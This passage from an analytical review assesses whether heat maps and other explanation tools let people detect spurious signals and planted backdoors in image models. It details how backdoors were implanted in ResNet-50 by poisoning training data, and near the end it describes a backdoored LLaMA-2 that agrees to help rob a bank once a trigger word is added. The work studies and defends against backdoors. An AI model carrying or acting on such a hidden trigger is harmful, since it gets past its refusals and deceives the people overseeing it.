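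The guide may not carry over to other experiments. Adebayo and colleagues justify it by noting that two images of random noise have an SSIM below 0.00023. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, applied the same three measures to made-up heat maps. In one set, the maps for a spurious network marked a planted stripe on the images where an ideal method should mark it, and the maps for a normal network marked the object. In another set, every map was random noise. The cause-for-concern value was 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise. SSIM depends on the range of pixel values that the software assumes, which may be why noise scored near zero in one study and near one in the other. A cause-for-concern value means little unless one knows what useless maps would score in the same set-up.

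The cause-for-concern measure also uses only images without the signal, but the engineer's X-rays can still contain a tag she doesn't know about. The source tag in the horse pictures, for instance, went unnoticed until heat maps of pictures that contained it led to its discovery. The measure can't be used to tell whether a person looking at the map of a tagged image will realise what it means.

### The blurred background

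The researchers consider the blur the hardest signal to detect. In the paper's appendix, the known-signal measure for the blur in the bone-age task falls to 0.21 for the gradient, 0.20 for SmoothGrad, 0.19 for Integrated Gradients and 0.13 for Guided Backpropagation. These maps match the answer key so poorly that they would give little confirmation even to someone who suspected the blur.

The cause-for-concern values suggest the opposite. For the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, they are lower for the blur than for the tag in all three tasks (for example, 0.28 against 0.37 for the gradient on hand X-rays). Taken at face value, this means that a network with the blur fault is easier to recognize as faulty from ordinary images than one with the tag fault. The researchers say that their finding for unknown signals "reverses" for the blur, but they still conclude that all the methods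 struggle with it. The two results are compatible if the maps look different without showing what is wrong. An engineer might then become suspicious of the network but never find the fault.

The blur figures are uncertain because two appendix tables appear to conflict. For the blur in the bone-age task, the first table gives known-signal scores of 0.21 for the gradient and 0.13 for Guided Backpropagation. The other gives 0.70 and 0.92 in a row that appears to measure the same thing, though the paper does not define the row's label. If both rows measure the match with the answer key, one of them is wrong, and the finding that heat maps miss the blur depends on the first table being correct.

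### Two other kinds of explanation

The study also covered two methods that do not produce heat maps. One is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as "hospital tag". The user collects images that contain the concept and trains a linear classifier to separate them from other images, using the activations $h$ in one of the network's hidden layers. The classifier's weights form a vector $\theta_C$ that points towards the concept. The sensitivity of class $k$ to the concept is then

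$$\nabla_h f_k(h)\cdot\theta_C,$$

where $f_k$ is the network's score for class $k$. A positive value means that the score rises as the activations move towards the concept.

TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. The researchers also ran it with only legitimate concepts, such as the finger joints and wrist bones that a radiologist examines to judge bone age. The ranking of those concepts did not differ significantly between spurious and normal networks. That result gives the engineer no reason to start testing for hospital tags, although it doesn't show that the rankings were the same. ACE, a tool designed to find concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

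The third method ranks training examples by influence. When a test image contained the signal, more of the top-ranked training images for a spurious network contained it too. So the engineer could find the tag if she happened to pick a tagged X-ray and noticed what the top-ranked images had in common. But a popular quality check, which counts how many of the top-ranked training images belong to the same class as the test image, would mislead her. It gave better results for spurious networks than for normal ones, as expected when every tagged training image belongs to one class.

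### An experiment with 200 people

The measures don't show what a person would decide, so the researchers also ran an experiment with 200 participants. According to the appendix, 30 were machine-learning researchers, 21 were practitioners, 50 were very familiar with the subject, 47 had limited familiarity and 52 had none, although the paper describes the participants as practitioners. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

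The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and did not tell the other. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training examples or, as a control, only the model's predictions. The researchers' 2020 study had no such control. The table gives the median ratings, and a dagger marks results the researchers report as statistically significant.

| Explanation | Not told: normal model | Not told: spurious model | Told: normal model | Told: spurious model |
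|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4† | 3† | 4† | 3 |
| TCAV | 4† | 3† | 3 | 2† |
| Influential examples | 3† | 3† | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

A good explanation should lower the rating of the spurious model. Adebayo and colleagues report that no method led uninformed participants to reject it conclusively, and that only TCAV led informed participants to do so. In the last column, the median for TCAV is 2, which is on the "not" side of the scale and significantly different from the control condition. Every other median for the spurious model is 3 or 4.

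The likely reason TCAV succeeded with informed participants is that it gives a named concept a score, so someone warned about a tag can read off whether the model responds to tags. With a heat map, the same person has to find the tag in the picture, judge how strongly the map highlights it compared with the dog, and decide how much that matters.

### What the ratings support

The researchers conclude that none of the methods is effective for people who don't know the signal, which is a stronger claim than their table supports. Uninformed participants with SmoothGrad gave the spurious model a median rating of 3, significantly lower than the 4 given by those who saw only predictions. The conclusion depends on treating a 3 as a failure to reject the model. But a rating scale has no chance level, so a 3 doesn't mean the participant was guessing. It may come from someone who has noticed something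 odd and isn't sure it matters. If a company deploys a model only when its testers are in favour, a drop from 4 to 3 could be enough to hold it back.

Explanations could also lower ratings by making people more distrustful in general. This may have happened with influential examples, where uninformed participants gave both the normal and the spurious model a median rating of 3. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, they gave the normal model a 4 and the spurious one a 3, while those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. Judging by these medians, the heat maps helped uninformed people tell the two models apart.

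I would be wary of putting much weight on one point, however.

 

Informed participants who saw only predictions gave the spurious model a median rating one point higher than the normal model's, so the medians can differ by a point, even in the wrong direction, when participants see no explanations. The daggers don't settle whether SmoothGrad widened the gap between the two models, and the paper reports no test of that. SmoothGrad has a dagger for the normal model even though its median there equals the control's, so the test behind the daggers must detect differences that the medians don't show.

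The ratings also don't show whether anyone noticed the signal. Participants gave reasons for their decisions, but the published results cover only the ratings. The paper also doesn't state whether the pictures they saw contained the signal, which matters because a heat map can't highlight a signal that isn't there. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the researchers make, namely that SmoothGrad made uninformed people somewhat less willing to recommend a faulty model but didn't lead most of them to reject it. The phrase "may be ineffective" in the paper's title fits the data better than the paper's conclusion does.

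### A trained classifier in place of a person

Cardozo and colleagues wanted a measure with a clear chance level, so they replaced the human judge with a neural network classifier. For each of three planted signals (a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole image), they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks on two collections of computer-generated shapes. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to tell which kind an explanation came from. The score is its accuracy on the remaining 60 networks, where guessing gives 50%.

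With Integrated Gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on the first collection, depending on the signal, and at least 98% of the time on the second. Surprisingly, its accuracy on the second collection was still 98% or higher even for images that had no signal and belonged to a class unconnected with it, compared with 59% to 69% for such images on the first. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in such maps from which a person could tell that the network was faulty.

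So heat maps of ordinary images can contain traces of a signal that the images themselves lack, and the cause-for-concern measure was meant to detect such traces. This does not help the engineer much, because she would have to know the signal to build the classifier. It learned from 140 networks that someone had already labelled as spurious or normal, with the same planted signal throughout. The images were also far simpler than X-rays, and the researchers did not test whether people fail to see the difference.

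### Using a heat map to confirm a suspicion

Adebayo and colleagues give narrower advice than the usual recommendation to inspect heat maps for faults. A heat map can help confirm that a model relies on a visible signal if the user already suspects this, chooses images that contain the signal, and computes the map for the class associated with it. In the bone-age task, that means using tagged X-rays and the score for "pre-puberty". A map of an untagged hand, or of the score for another stage, may show nothing unusual even though the network depends on the tag.

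The heat maps also gave false alarms, marking the tag for normal networks, so a user who suspects a tag needs a further check and can calculate the spurious score directly. The researchers used this score, not heat maps, to decide which of their networks were spurious.

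## Heat maps compared with simpler displays for finding a model's bias

People's ratings of a model don't show whether they noticed its bias. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants in pilot studies called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. Other experiments avoid this problem by asking what the model relies on or what it will predict next, because researchers can mark the answers right or wrong.

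### Captions in the picture

The claim that people with heat maps perform near chance often refers to an experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), the paper that introduced TCAV. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues trained networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in pictures with a word written at the bottom. The word always named the object in one network's training pictures, but in another's it was always a random word such as "rabbit", so reading it could not help.

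Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each judged one of these two networks. They saw heat maps from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, in sets of four images from one class. For each set, they rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network, from 1 to 10, and how confident they were, from 1 to 5. The workers correctly identified which of the two mattered more only 52% of the time, when chance was 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

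Some maps seem to have pointed people towards the right answer and others away from it, and the two effects nearly cancelled out, so the 52% average doesn't mean that everyone was guessing. Whenever one method's maps led people to the right answer, the other's did not. For cabs, participants rated the caption as more important to the network trained with matching captions, which the researchers counted as wrong.

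The answer key for that network is questionable. Kim's group tested the networks on pictures without captions and took high accuracy as evidence that a network relied on the picture. But Zhou's objection to the data set of dogs and birds applies here too. High accuracy without captions shows only that the picture is enough for the network to classify correctly. The network could still rely more on the caption when both are present.

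The correct answer is much more certain for the network trained on random words, but participants did poorly there too. For cabs, they saw no clear difference in importance between the picture and a word that had never helped to predict the label. Clark's group later found false alarms with watermarks, which may explain this result.

The experiment also had no control condition, so it can't show whether people answered more accurately with the maps than they would have without them. Someone who ignored the maps and always chose the picture would have been right about the cabs for both networks.

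### Predicting a biased classifier

Heat maps did much better in a study that let people learn from examples. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) again used huskies and wolves, with a classifier that relied on backgrounds such as snow and grass. Participants had to work out the classifier's rule and predict its output for new photographs.

In each of three sessions, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new ones without seeing any explanation. The classifier was wrong about half of the photographs, so anyone who just named the animal would score 50%. Each participant saw only one kind of display, so any advantage of the maps can't come from a second look at the same pictures, as it could in the original husky demonstration.

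One group studied the photographs and predictions alone. Another also saw maps of what stands out visually in each photograph, made without using the classifier. This control tests whether any coloured overlay helps, perhaps by making people pay more attention. The other six groups saw maps from attribution methods, including Occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes. Each group had about 30 people. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions after each session.

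| Display during training | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 55.7 | 66.2 | 62.9 |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 53.3 | 61.0 | 61.4 |
| Gradient | 53.9 | 69.6 | 73.3 |
| Gradient times input | 65.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 67.4 | 72.8 | 73.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 68.7 | 75.3 | 78.0 |
| Occlusion | 71.0 | 75.7 | 78.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6 | 85.7 | 84.1 |

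People predicted the classifier's output significantly better with Grad-CAM, Occlusion or SmoothGrad than with no map. After five examples with Grad-CAM, they did better than the group without maps did after fifteen. Unrelated maps didn't help, so the improvement must come from information about the classifier in the attribution maps. The evidence is thin for Colin and colleagues' suggestion that a wrong explanation is worse than none, since the unrelated maps lowered scores by only about three percentage points here and slightly raised them on another data set.

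This is good evidence that heat maps can help people discover a bias for themselves. It is more encouraging than the deployment ratings from uninformed participants in Adebayo's 2022 study, though predicting a model's output is a different task from judging the model. The participants here also had a hint that testers often lack, because half of the predictions they studied were wrong. The model therefore had to be relying on something other than the animal.

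### Faults without a place of their own

Colin's group repeated the experiment with two plant families whose leaves people could not tell apart by shape. Without maps, participants predicted the classifier's answer correctly about 75% of the time across the three sessions. The gradient method, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients raised this significantly, to between 83% and 85%. The gradient method was among the best on this task even though it had been one of the least useful for the huskies, so a good result on one task does not reliably predict a good result on another.

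The third task used photographs of red foxes and kit foxes, chosen because a standard network often confused the two. Participants scored 60% without maps and between 54% and 60% with them, and no method gave a significant benefit.

The researchers considered three possible reasons for this failure. One was that the maps for the foxes might be less faithful to the network, but faithfulness, measured with the usual pixel-removal test, did not explain the difference. On the two tasks where maps helped, some of the least useful methods had among the best faithfulness scores. The complexity of the maps, measured by how well the image files compressed, did not explain the failure either.

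The remaining explanation was that the highlighted regions looked too similar in the two classes. A map can show that the network uses a fox's ears without showing whether their width, shape or colour matters. The researchers measured this similarity and found that maps were less useful on tasks where it was higher. The pattern rests on only three tasks, which differ in many other ways, but the explanation is plausible. Snow behind a wolf looks nothing like grass behind a husky, so a map that highlights the background is almost enough to work out the classifier's rule.

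*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a thesis that includes this study, concludes that heat maps are enough to find biases in simple settings but are ineffective in complex ones. "Complex" may be the wrong word, because a photograph of a fox is no more complicated than one of a husky, but a person needs to know more about the highlighted region to predict the network's answer for the fox.

Sixt and colleagues built this difficulty into generated images of two abstract animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in whether one pair of legs points inwards or outwards. Where the legs were ambiguous, the animal's colour helped to predict its class. The shape of the blocks was also linked to the class but added no information in the ambiguous cases. The background and the animal's posture were unrelated to the class. Colour, block shape and legs all occupy the same part of the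 picture, so highlighting the animal would not reveal which of them matters.

The researchers changed one attribute at a time to check which ones the trained network used. Changing the legs reversed 42% of predictions, compared with 7% for colour and 4% for block shape. Changing the background reversed 2.6%, but the effect on the score had no consistent direction, so they counted the background as irrelevant.

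The simplest display in the study was a grid of 50 pictures sorted into five columns, from "very certain" Peekies to "very certain" Stretchies. It contained no explanation beyond the network's own outputs. Other participants saw counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change for the network's score to change. The network first turns a picture $x$ into features $\varphi(x)$ and then calculates the score $w^\top\varphi(x)+b$. Because $\varphi$ can be run backwards, one can shift the features along $w$ and turn the result back into a picture:

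$$\tilde x=\varphi^{-1}\bigl(\varphi(x)+\alpha w\bigr)$$

The step size $\alpha$ controls how far the score moves. A third group saw automatically discovered concepts, displayed as rows of pictures with highlighted regions.

The researchers kept 192 of the 240 participants after removing those whose written answers suggested copying or serious misunderstanding. Participants said whether each of the five attributes was relevant to the network, so guessing would give 50%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

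| Display | All attributes | Legs | Colour | Block shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grid | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 |
| Counterfactual images | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Concepts | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 |

The plain grid did far better than concepts, whose overall figure is 31.7% in the paper's text but 32.2% when averaged across the five attributes.

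Overall, the counterfactual images were not significantly better than the grid. They helped more people notice the legs and the colour, but they also led more people to think, wrongly, that the background mattered. Twelve participants noticed slight changes in the background of these images and concluded that it was relevant. The grid didn't cause that mistake, but people who used it often missed the colour bias. Many participants who missed it expected a relevant feature to decide every case, and dismissed colour because both animals came in blue. People could make the same mistake with a hospital tag that appears on most but not all cancer scans.

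The result for concepts is well below chance, so participants drew systematically wrong conclusions. About four in five said the background was relevant, and only a third said colour was. Written answers show that many struggled to interpret highlights covering the whole animal, which might have referred to its colour, shape or rotation.

Sixt's group did not test heat maps. Because the concept display also highlights regions, the result gives some reason to expect that heat maps would struggle with overlapping features. However, the highlights show where a concept appears, not how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. The study does show that sorting a model's outputs can be a strong alternative to an explanation.

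### A border that only one model used

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) tested people on both a biased and an unbiased model, whereas the husky, leaf and fox experiments included no unbiased model. One of its two image classifiers had learned to use a thick black border around the picture, and the other had not. Participants saw explanations of both classifiers' predictions for pictures with the border and said whether the border had affected each prediction. They knew what fault to look for, but the border was equally visible in both cases, so they had to rely on the explanations.

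The researchers were testing their own method, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which extends LRP. An ordinary LRP map adds together everything that the network responded to. CRP separates these contributions by letting relevance pass only through chosen units of a hidden layer:

$$R_i=\sum_j m_j\,\frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}w_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

This is the LRP formula with an added factor $m_j$, which is 1 for the chosen units and 0 for the others in that layer. The result is a separate map for each concept that the units encode, showing where the network detected it. Beside the map, the display shows other pictures in which the same units contributed strongly to a prediction, which suggest what the concept is.

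For each method, 25 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged the explanations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each classifier, where guessing would score 50% on average.

| Method | Classifier that used the border | Classifier that ignored the border |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7 | 49.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9 | 52.6 |
| CRP with example pictures | 89.1 | 72.6 |

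Grad-CAM was the best of the four ordinary attribution methods and Integrated Gradients was the worst, with LRP and SHAP between them. Grad-CAM looks fairly useful in the first column, but its users also thought the border mattered in 47% of the cases where it did not. If half of the inspected models used the border, a user who said it mattered would be right 61% of the time with Grad-CAM and 76% with CRP.

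CRP's advantage fits the explanation that people need to know what the network detects as well as where. But CRP users had both separate maps and example pictures, and either might explain the advantage, so the result doesn't cleanly test that idea. Achtibat and colleagues also caution that people's prior knowledge of the border may have affected the results.

### What separates the successes from the failures

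The table brings the experiments together. Scores from Colin's group are averages over the three sessions.

| Study | Fault or feature | Display | Control condition | Chance level | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Caption in the picture | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad | None | 50% | 52% |
| Colin and colleagues, huskies | Background | Six attribution methods | No map; unrelated map | 50% | 62% with no map, 59% with unrelated maps, 66–82% with attributions |
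| Colin and colleagues, leaves | Details of the leaf | Six attribution methods | No map; unrelated map | 50% | 75% with no map, 77% with unrelated maps, 80–85% with attributions |
| Colin and colleagues, foxes | Unknown cause of errors | Six attribution methods | No map; unrelated map | 50% | 60% with no map, 56% with unrelated maps, 54–60% with attributions |
| Sixt and colleagues | Colour and block shape, besides the legs | Counterfactual images; concepts | Plain grid of predictions | 50% | 81% with grid, 85% with counterfactuals, 32% with concepts |
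| Achtibat and colleagues | Black border | Four attribution methods; CRP | None; a classifier that ignored the border | 50% | For the two classifiers: 54% and 50% with Integrated Gradients, 75% and 53% with Grad-CAM, 89% and 73% with CRP |

A heat map may reveal a bias when the misleading feature occupies its own part of the image. Maps helped most with the wolves, where that feature was the snow behind them. They helped less with the foxes and the block animals, where the relevant difference was in the appearance of a region that matters in both classes.

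But the caption and the border also had distinct locations, so a distinct location isn't enough. The results depended partly on the attribution method. Grad-CAM did best among the attribution methods for both the huskies and the border, perhaps because its coarse regions make it easy to see whether the network is using the middle of the picture or the area around it. Integrated Gradients produces much finer maps, and its users did little better than guessing about the border.

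The task also affects how useful heat maps are. Colin's participants only had to learn what a biased classifier does, and a map that marks snowy backgrounds would help with that even if it also marked them for sound classifiers. The border study and the network with random captions required people to recognise that a visible feature did not matter, and ordinary heat maps did badly in both. These experiments differ in too many ways to show how much each factor contributes, but the weak results for sound models match the false alarms that Clark's and Adebayo's groups found by measuring the maps directly.

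Direct replications are hard to find. *DEXTER* (2025), a newer explanation tool, generates images to show what a classifier responds to. In its user study, 100 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged how well these images matched the regions that the classifier attended to. This task tests whether two displays agree, so people could do it well without recognising a bias.

In the closest recent experiment, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues knew how correct each map was. They showed 200 people charts of measurements over time, which a simulated AI sorted into two classes by a known rule. Depending on the group, the highlighted stretch of each chart overlapped the part that determined the class by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more from the highlighted charts alone.

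Accuracy was lower at 70% overlap than at 100%, but did not fall further at 55%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants predicted well above chance. The highlighting showed them where to look, but they still had to work out which pattern there decided the class. Baer and colleagues did not include a group without highlighting, so they did not measure how much correct highlighting helps.

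Some participants predicted the AI's answers accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it used. This is a reason for caution about the husky result, since someone can predict "wolf" for snowy pictures because they look bright, without identifying snow as the fault.

People's sense of how well they understand a model does not make up for these weaknesses. In the border study, users of Integrated Gradients were the most confident, at about 77%, and had the worst results. They and the LRP users also rated their maps the clearest, while CRP users rated theirs the least clear but gave the most correct answers. Baer's group found that participants' ratings tracked their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct, and someone inspecting a real model cannot know whether it is.

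## Finding implanted backdoors in image models and hidden behaviour in language models

In the experiments with huskies, captions and borders, the pictures that participants saw contained the misleading feature. Someone checking a network for a backdoor usually has no picture with the trigger. For *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 backdoors to find out which tools help in that situation. They tested attribution methods without people, and then tested people with a different class of tool. The participants never saw a heat map, so the common summary of the paper, that people using heat maps scored near chance, is wrong.

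### Twelve backdoors in one network

The researchers started with ResNet-50, a standard network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and trained it for two more passes over data they had tampered with. For a patch trigger, they pasted a small picture such as a smiley into one image in 3,000, at a random position, and changed the label. They varied the patch's colours and blurred its edges so that the network could not rely on a sharp outline. For a style trigger, they redrew whole images in a texture such as jaguar fur, again one in 3,000. For a natural-object trigger, they used a detector to find photographs that already contained an object such as a fork, and relabelled about one image in 1,500 without altering the picture.

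| Trigger | Kind | Works on | Network's answer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley | Patch | Any image | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any image | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | Any image | Vizsla (a dog breed) | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any image | Ice cream | 100% |
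| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | Style | Ladles | Capuchin monkey | 82.0% |
| Fork | Natural object | Any image | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural object | Any image | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Natural object | Any image | Mobile phone | 37.2% |
| Donut | Natural object | Any image | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

Four of the backdoors need a particular object as well as the trigger. To teach the network that a green star matters only on a wallet, the researchers also put the star on other objects and left those images correctly labelled. Implanting the backdoors lowered the network's accuracy on clean images by 2.9 percentage points, which nobody would notice without the original network for comparison.

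The natural-object backdoors are the weakest, but Casper and colleagues think they may be the most realistic. A network learns to link forks with cicadas in much the same way as an ordinary network learns to link forks with food.

### Sixteen attribution methods and an edge detector

For the first test, the researchers assumed that the user already had images with the trigger. They pasted patch triggers into 100 images and computed heat maps with 16 attribution methods, for the ResNet-50 and for a VGG-19 network with the same patch backdoors. They scored each map by its pixel-by-pixel correlation with a mask that is 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere.

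The attribution methods were compared with an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in an image without using the network. A pasted smiley has many edges, so the edge detector partly matches the mask. An attribution method that scores no higher may be responding only to the image.

Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. The gradient method, LIME, a sampling version of SHAP and two other methods that alter the input beat it only modestly on average. Casper and colleagues report no such advantage for the other ten methods, which include Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and LRP.

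This is a poor result for the methods, but the scoring also favours coarse maps. The trigger covers 64 × 64 of the image's 224 × 224 pixels, a share of $p\approx 0.08$. Suppose a map marks a fraction $q$ of the trigger's pixels equally and nothing else in the image. Its correlation with the mask is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-p)}{1-qp}}.$$

For $q=0.1$ this is only about 0.30, although anyone looking at the map could see where the trigger was. Occlusion covers blocks of pixels, so its maps fill in the trigger more evenly. Positive and negative scores inside the trigger also cancel out in the correlation. A low correlation therefore doesn't show that a person would have missed the trigger.

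The answer key is too strict for the green star and the strawberry. The network has to recognise the wallet as well as the star, so a correct map should mark both. The researchers also didn't compute maps for a network without backdoors. Clark's group found that maps highlighted watermarks whether or not they had served as shortcuts, so Occlusion might have marked the smiley even in a network where it was harmless.

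### A trigger that is not in the picture

An attribution method divides credit for an output among the input's features, so it can't assign credit to a smiley that isn't in the image.

A missing feature can still matter if its absence helps predict the class, as with the red square in Bacha and George's experiment. But the smiley appeared in one picture in 3,000, at random positions, so using its absence would barely have helped the network predict the class.

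Someone who has a picture with the trigger may not need a heat map. If a network classifies a wallet with a green star on it as an orangutan, a person can see both the mistake and the star. Casper and colleagues argue that looking directly at how a network handles such data can serve the same purpose as an attribution.

The attribution test left out backdoors triggered by natural objects, where heat maps might help most. Forks appear in ordinary photographs, so a user could come across a crowded dinner table that the network classifies as a cicada. Many things in such a picture could cause the error, and a map that singled out the fork would be a useful clue.

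### Synthesised triggers, shown to 1,000 people

Feature synthesis tools don't need a picture with the trigger, because they generate one from the network. The user names a target class, and the tool searches for a picture that pushes the network towards it. The method called adversarial patch, for instance, looks for the patch $\delta$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Bigl[L\bigl(f(A(x,\delta,t)),\,y\bigr)\Bigr]+\lambda R(\delta).$$

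Here $A(x,\delta,t)$ is the image $x$ with the patch $\delta$ pasted in, $t$ is a random position and distortion, $y$ is the target class and $L$ is the loss. The term $R$ penalises speckled patches, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. If the network has a backdoor for the bullfrog class, the search may produce a patch that resembles a smiley.

It may also produce a bullfrog, or something that looks like noise. The tools differ mainly in how they try to avoid this. TABOR, a method from security research, penalises large patches. Feature visualisation creates an image that strongly activates one unit of the network. Robust feature-level adversaries use an image generator to draw the patch, so that it looks more like a real object. SNAFUE, one of two new tools in the paper, makes such patches and then searches 265,457 natural image patches for those that the network represents most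 similarly to the generated ones.

The researchers recruited 1,000 people and divided them into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw pictures from a different tool, and the tenth saw the pictures from all nine. For each backdoor, participants chose which of eight options the pictures resembled, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The wrong options had colours or meanings similar to the right one.

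No single tool brought the average above 50%. The best were SNAFUE, two versions of robust feature-level adversaries, and one version of feature visualisation applied to the target class. All nine tools combined did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two other versions of feature visualisation and TABOR showed no convincing sign of success, and no tool reliably helped people recognise the style triggers.

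Scores of nearly 50% are well above chance, but participants had a much easier task than a real auditor. The tools were given the target class and, where it mattered, the class of object the trigger worked on. An auditor without a specific suspicion would have to search all 1,000 classes. The tools would also produce pictures for classes without a backdoor, and the study didn't measure how often people would mistake those pictures for triggers.

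Chance is also an uncertain baseline. Casper and colleagues suspect that people who saw useless pictures didn't choose at random, and that TABOR's noise sometimes happened to resemble the right option more than it resembled the others. A control group that saw pictures synthesised from a clean network would have shown how often this happened.

The researchers tested CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches another image or a description, on the same questions. People did better and more consistently than CLIP, so the researchers recommended human trials until automated evaluation improved. CLIP was two years old in 2023, so the result may not hold for current models.

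Even when the researchers added the four patch triggers to the collection of natural patches, SNAFUE ranked the correct one in its top ten in only two cases. But it also found natural faults in a smaller network without backdoors. For example, pasting a cat onto a photocopier could make the network classify the photocopier as a printer. Such finds matter because, as Casper and colleagues point out, networks tend to learn planted backdoors unusually strongly, which may make them easier to find than natural faults.

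### The competition of 2024

The same network contained four more backdoors, which the researchers had kept secret. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest with two challenges. Entrants could try to beat the best earlier result on the 12 known backdoors, in which people had chosen correctly 49% of the time, or try to identify the secret triggers by any means.

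The team led by Yun beat the 49% record with RFLA-Gen2, which trains an image generator to draw patches. It penalises patches that resemble the target class and looks for differences between the predictions of the backdoored network and a clean one. The other entries with new methods were:

- Prototype Generation, which synthesises varied images of the target class with few constraints on how they look.
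- FEUD, which synthesises a rough trigger, uses CLIP to describe it in words and then has an image generator redraw it.
- TextCAVs, a version of TCAV that needs only the name of a concept. It ranks concepts by how much more sensitive the backdoored network is to them than a clean network.

A fifth entrant used SNAFUE on the secret backdoors. The table shows the entrants' guesses.

| Secret trigger | Network's answer | Success rate | SNAFUE | Prototype Generation | FEUD | TextCAVs | RFLA-Gen2 |
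|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24.2% | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Carrot | Drum | 32.2% | Barrel | Correct | Basket | Correct | Correct |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 17.6% | White dog | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40.0% | Boxing gloves | Christmas tree | Correct | Correct | Correct |

These results are more impressive than the multiple-choice scores, because a lucky guess was very unlikely without options to choose from. Four of the five entrants found even the chair, which worked less than a fifth of the time. In some of its mistakes, SNAFUE had apparently found features of the target class instead of the trigger, since a barrel looks like a drum and boxing gloves go with a punching bag.

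However, the entrants were specialists who knew the target classes and knew that each trigger was a natural object. The two entries that identified all four triggers also compared the network with a clean one, which someone who downloads a model may not have. People still could not identify the style triggers in the first challenge, though several methods had by then helped them recognise the patches and natural objects.

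### Automated detection

An automated detector estimates whether a trained model contains a backdoor, without a person having to recognise anything. TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, began funding such detectors in 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches.

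Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when reference models are available, but a backdoor's traces become statistically insignificant in large models. Trigger inversion reconstructs a trigger from the model, as the synthesis tools do. It needs much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

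As part of this work, a team at SRI International looked for anomalies in patterns of attention and attribution. A detector of this kind, like the trained classifier that Cardozo's group used, could respond to differences between maps that would mean nothing to a person.

A detector that works on image models often fails on language models, and adapting one to a new domain took the teams significant work. Removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model remains an unsolved problem. Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models. These models accept too many inputs to search, and a trigger may be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation instead of a particular word.

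Researchers in the programme also studied what happens inside a language model when a known trigger is present. They asked a backdoored version of LLaMA-2 for help robbing a bank. It refused, but when they added the trigger "CalatheaOrnata" to the request, it agreed. They then measured attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier word as it processes a later one. The weights on the trigger were high during the reply, and the researchers concluded that the reply depended on the trigger.

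The two replies had already shown that dependence. The attention scores would be a weak clue for someone who didn't know the trigger, because the markers that separate the speakers' turns also received a lot of attention. The model splits "CalatheaOrnata" into seven pieces, and the researchers added up the attention to all seven. Even if the model had spread its attention evenly, the trigger would have scored seven times as high as a word made of a single piece.

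### Auditing language models for hidden behaviour

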